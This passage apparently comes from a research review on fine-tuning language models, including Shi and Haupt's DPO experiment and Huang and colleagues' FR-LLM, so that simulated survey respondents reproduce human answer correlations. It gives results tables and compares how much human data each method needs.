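Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to see whether this would bring the correlations between its answers closer to those found in people. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model.

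Shi and Haupt used real philosophers' positions as the preferred answers. They created the rejected answers by reversing those positions, so that "accept" became "reject" and "lean toward" became "lean against". They trained on 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the correlation distribution | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| JS divergence of the correlation distribution | 0.200 | 0.146 |
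| Average entropy of answers to a question, in bits | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| KL divergence of the answers | 5.53 | 8.23 |

The histogram of correlations became more like the human one, and the KL divergence between them fell by 60%. But the answers became less varied and less like those of real philosophers. On 15 questions, every simulated philosopher gave the same answer.

The pattern correlation with the human data rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, so the improved histogram does not mean that the model learned which philosophical views go together. If all 15 questions with unanimous answers were among the 100 compared, more than a quarter of the pairs dropped out of the comparison after training.

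Variety fell on average, but it rose sharply on some questions and fell sharply on others. Entropy rose from 0.53 to 1.42 bits on whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and fell from 1.19 to 0.71 bits on whether abortion is permissible. The share of the model's replies outside the permitted options also rose, from 6.1% before training to 10.6% after, mostly because the model answered with a "combination of views".

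Shi and Haupt suggest that the model had too few examples, fitted them too closely, or learned a single "correct" position from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, but they did not test these explanations. Another possible reason is that each comparison concerned only one answer, so the training objective did not directly reward the model for giving a philosopher the right combination of answers.

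### Training on complete questionnaires

Huang and colleagues designed FullRespondent-LLM (FR-LLM) to learn these combinations of answers. They fine-tune two copies of a language model on different tasks. The share model receives a person's background and one question, and learns how often people with that background choose each option. The respondent model learns from complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's background and their previous answers, with the questions in a new random order each time.

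To simulate a population, the respondent model answers the full questionnaire 16 times for each background. A program then selects among the completed questionnaires so that the answer shares within each group, such as people of the same country, gender and age, match the share model's predictions.

Suppose the respondent model produces these combinations of answers to two yes/no questions, while the share model predicts that 60% of people say yes to the first question and 50% to the second.

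| Answers | Respondent model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 30% | 40% |
| Yes, no | 20% | 20% |
| No, yes | 10% | 10% |
| No, no | 40% | 30% |
| Yes to the first question | 50% | 60% |
| Yes to the second question | 40% | 50% |

The program makes "yes, yes" questionnaires more common and "no, no" questionnaires less common, without editing any of them. This is its main difference from the calibration that Bang and colleagues used, which changes the answers to each question separately. In the example, the correlation between the questions stays at 0.41.

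In general, if P(y) is the respondent model's probability of a complete set of answers y, the program looks for new probabilities Q(y) that match the predicted shares and minimise

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log[Q(y) / P(y)]

The solution multiplies P(y) by one weight for each answer in the questionnaire and rescales the result. This preserves the odds ratio between any two answers when the other answers are held constant. In the example, the odds ratio is (30 × 40) / (20 × 10) = 6 before selection and (40 × 30) / (20 × 10) = 6 after it. Correlations can change somewhat, because they also depend on the answer shares. If the share model predicts poorly, selection can make the simulation worse.

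### Tests on new questions and countries

Huang and colleagues tested FR-LLM on two questionnaires. The first was the European Social Survey's 21-question human values scale. They trained on 28,268 people's answers to nine questions about four values, then tested on twelve questions about six other values, on people from five other countries, or on both. The second was a 12-question scale of teachers' confidence in their own abilities, for which they trained on answers from 12,000 teachers.

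The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the hardest test on the values scale, which uses both new questions and new countries. The first three columns are JS divergences from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column is the average error in Cronbach's alpha.

| Method | Single answers | Combinations within one value | Combinations across two values | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
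| No training | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.296 | 0.470 |
| Training on single questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.378 |
| Training on questions in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.184 | 0.099 |
| FR-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.078 |

FR-LLM had the lowest error in alpha and in combinations of answers within a trait in all twelve cases, which covered two questionnaires, two models and three kinds of test. It matched single answers about as well as the model trained only on single questions.

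Most of this improvement came from learning complete questionnaires. On new questions in familiar countries, the respondent model's error in alpha was 0.076 before selection and 0.078 after it. Selection did improve the combinations of answers, lowering the divergence within a value from 0.028 to 0.022. Resampled human answers differed by less than 0.001, so FR-LLM remained well short of the human-to-human benchmark.

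These results mainly concern correlations that were too weak. In one test on teachers, training on single questions gave an error in alpha of 0.83. Alpha cannot exceed 1, so the simulated value must have been far below the human one unless the teachers' own answers were almost unrelated. When questions were answered separately, the correlation between those about the same trait was lost. FR-LLM restored much of it, but this is a different problem from political opinions on unrelated issues being too strongly correlated. The most relevant evidence is the column for combinations across two values, where FR-LLM's gains were proportionally smaller.

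The new questions also came from the same questionnaire as the training questions and had the same format and answer scale, so the tests do not show whether training on human values would help a model simulate opinions about taxes.

Huang and colleagues also used FR-LLM for a business decision. They trained it on 294 people's answers to a survey about small treats, then used the simulated answers to choose a price and an amount of stock. The best choice depends on whether frequent buyers also pay more. When profit was calculated from 97 other people's answers, FR-LLM gave the highest profit, but its advantage over training in a fixed question order could have been due to chance.

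### How much human data each remedy needs

| Remedy | Human data |
|---|---|
| Temperature, diversity instruction or backstory | None, except to choose the settings |
| Calibration | Answer shares for every question, overall or by party |
| LPP | The same answer shares, plus individual answers from one survey to design the personas |
| Real answers in each prompt | A completed questionnaire from every person simulated |
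| Shi and Haupt's fine-tuning | 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers |
| FR-LLM | Complete questionnaires from 1,000 to 28,268 people on the values scale |

LPP needs the least new data of the methods that improved correlations without making answers less reliable. Bang and colleagues designed it with the individual answers of 311 people on the opinion-piece survey, then changed only the names of the issues for the other surveys. The answer shares do not have to be current. When the researchers calibrated the 2024 GSS simulation with shares from 2022, LPP's RMSE at matched reliability was 0.14 for Qwen and 0.13 for Gemma, still lower than any other persona's.

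Including each person's real survey answers in the prompt supplies individual differences directly, but the researcher must already have surveyed everyone in the sample. The method suits a company that wants to add questions to an old survey. It is of little use for simulating a population that nobody has surveyed.

FR-LLM may need fewer questionnaires to learn how answers combine than to learn how common each answer is. When it was trained on 1,000 people instead of 28,268, its error in alpha was lower (0.066 compared with 0.078), and the divergence for combinations of answers within a value was almost the same (0.022 compared with 0.021). The divergence for single answers was more than twice as high (0.054 compared with 0.024). The two tests used different groups of people, so the comparison is only approximate.

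Even smaller samples may help, but the evidence is mixed. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their 74 pilot respondents and examined how twelve traits, such as age and open-mindedness, correlated with people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. They compared the simulated correlations with the human ones using a concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if both the pattern and the strength match. A prompt that used no pilot data and asked about one claim at a time scored 0.80. Fine-tuning scored 0.85 when an added classifier chose among the options, but only 0.60 when the model wrote its answers as text.

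A researcher who has complete answers to the exact questions being studied could also fit the Gaussian copula that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used, which needs no language model. Fine-tuning is more useful when the questions or the population are new. The researcher still needs some people to each answer several of the new questions, because she cannot tell from answer shares alone whether fine-tuning has restored the correlations.
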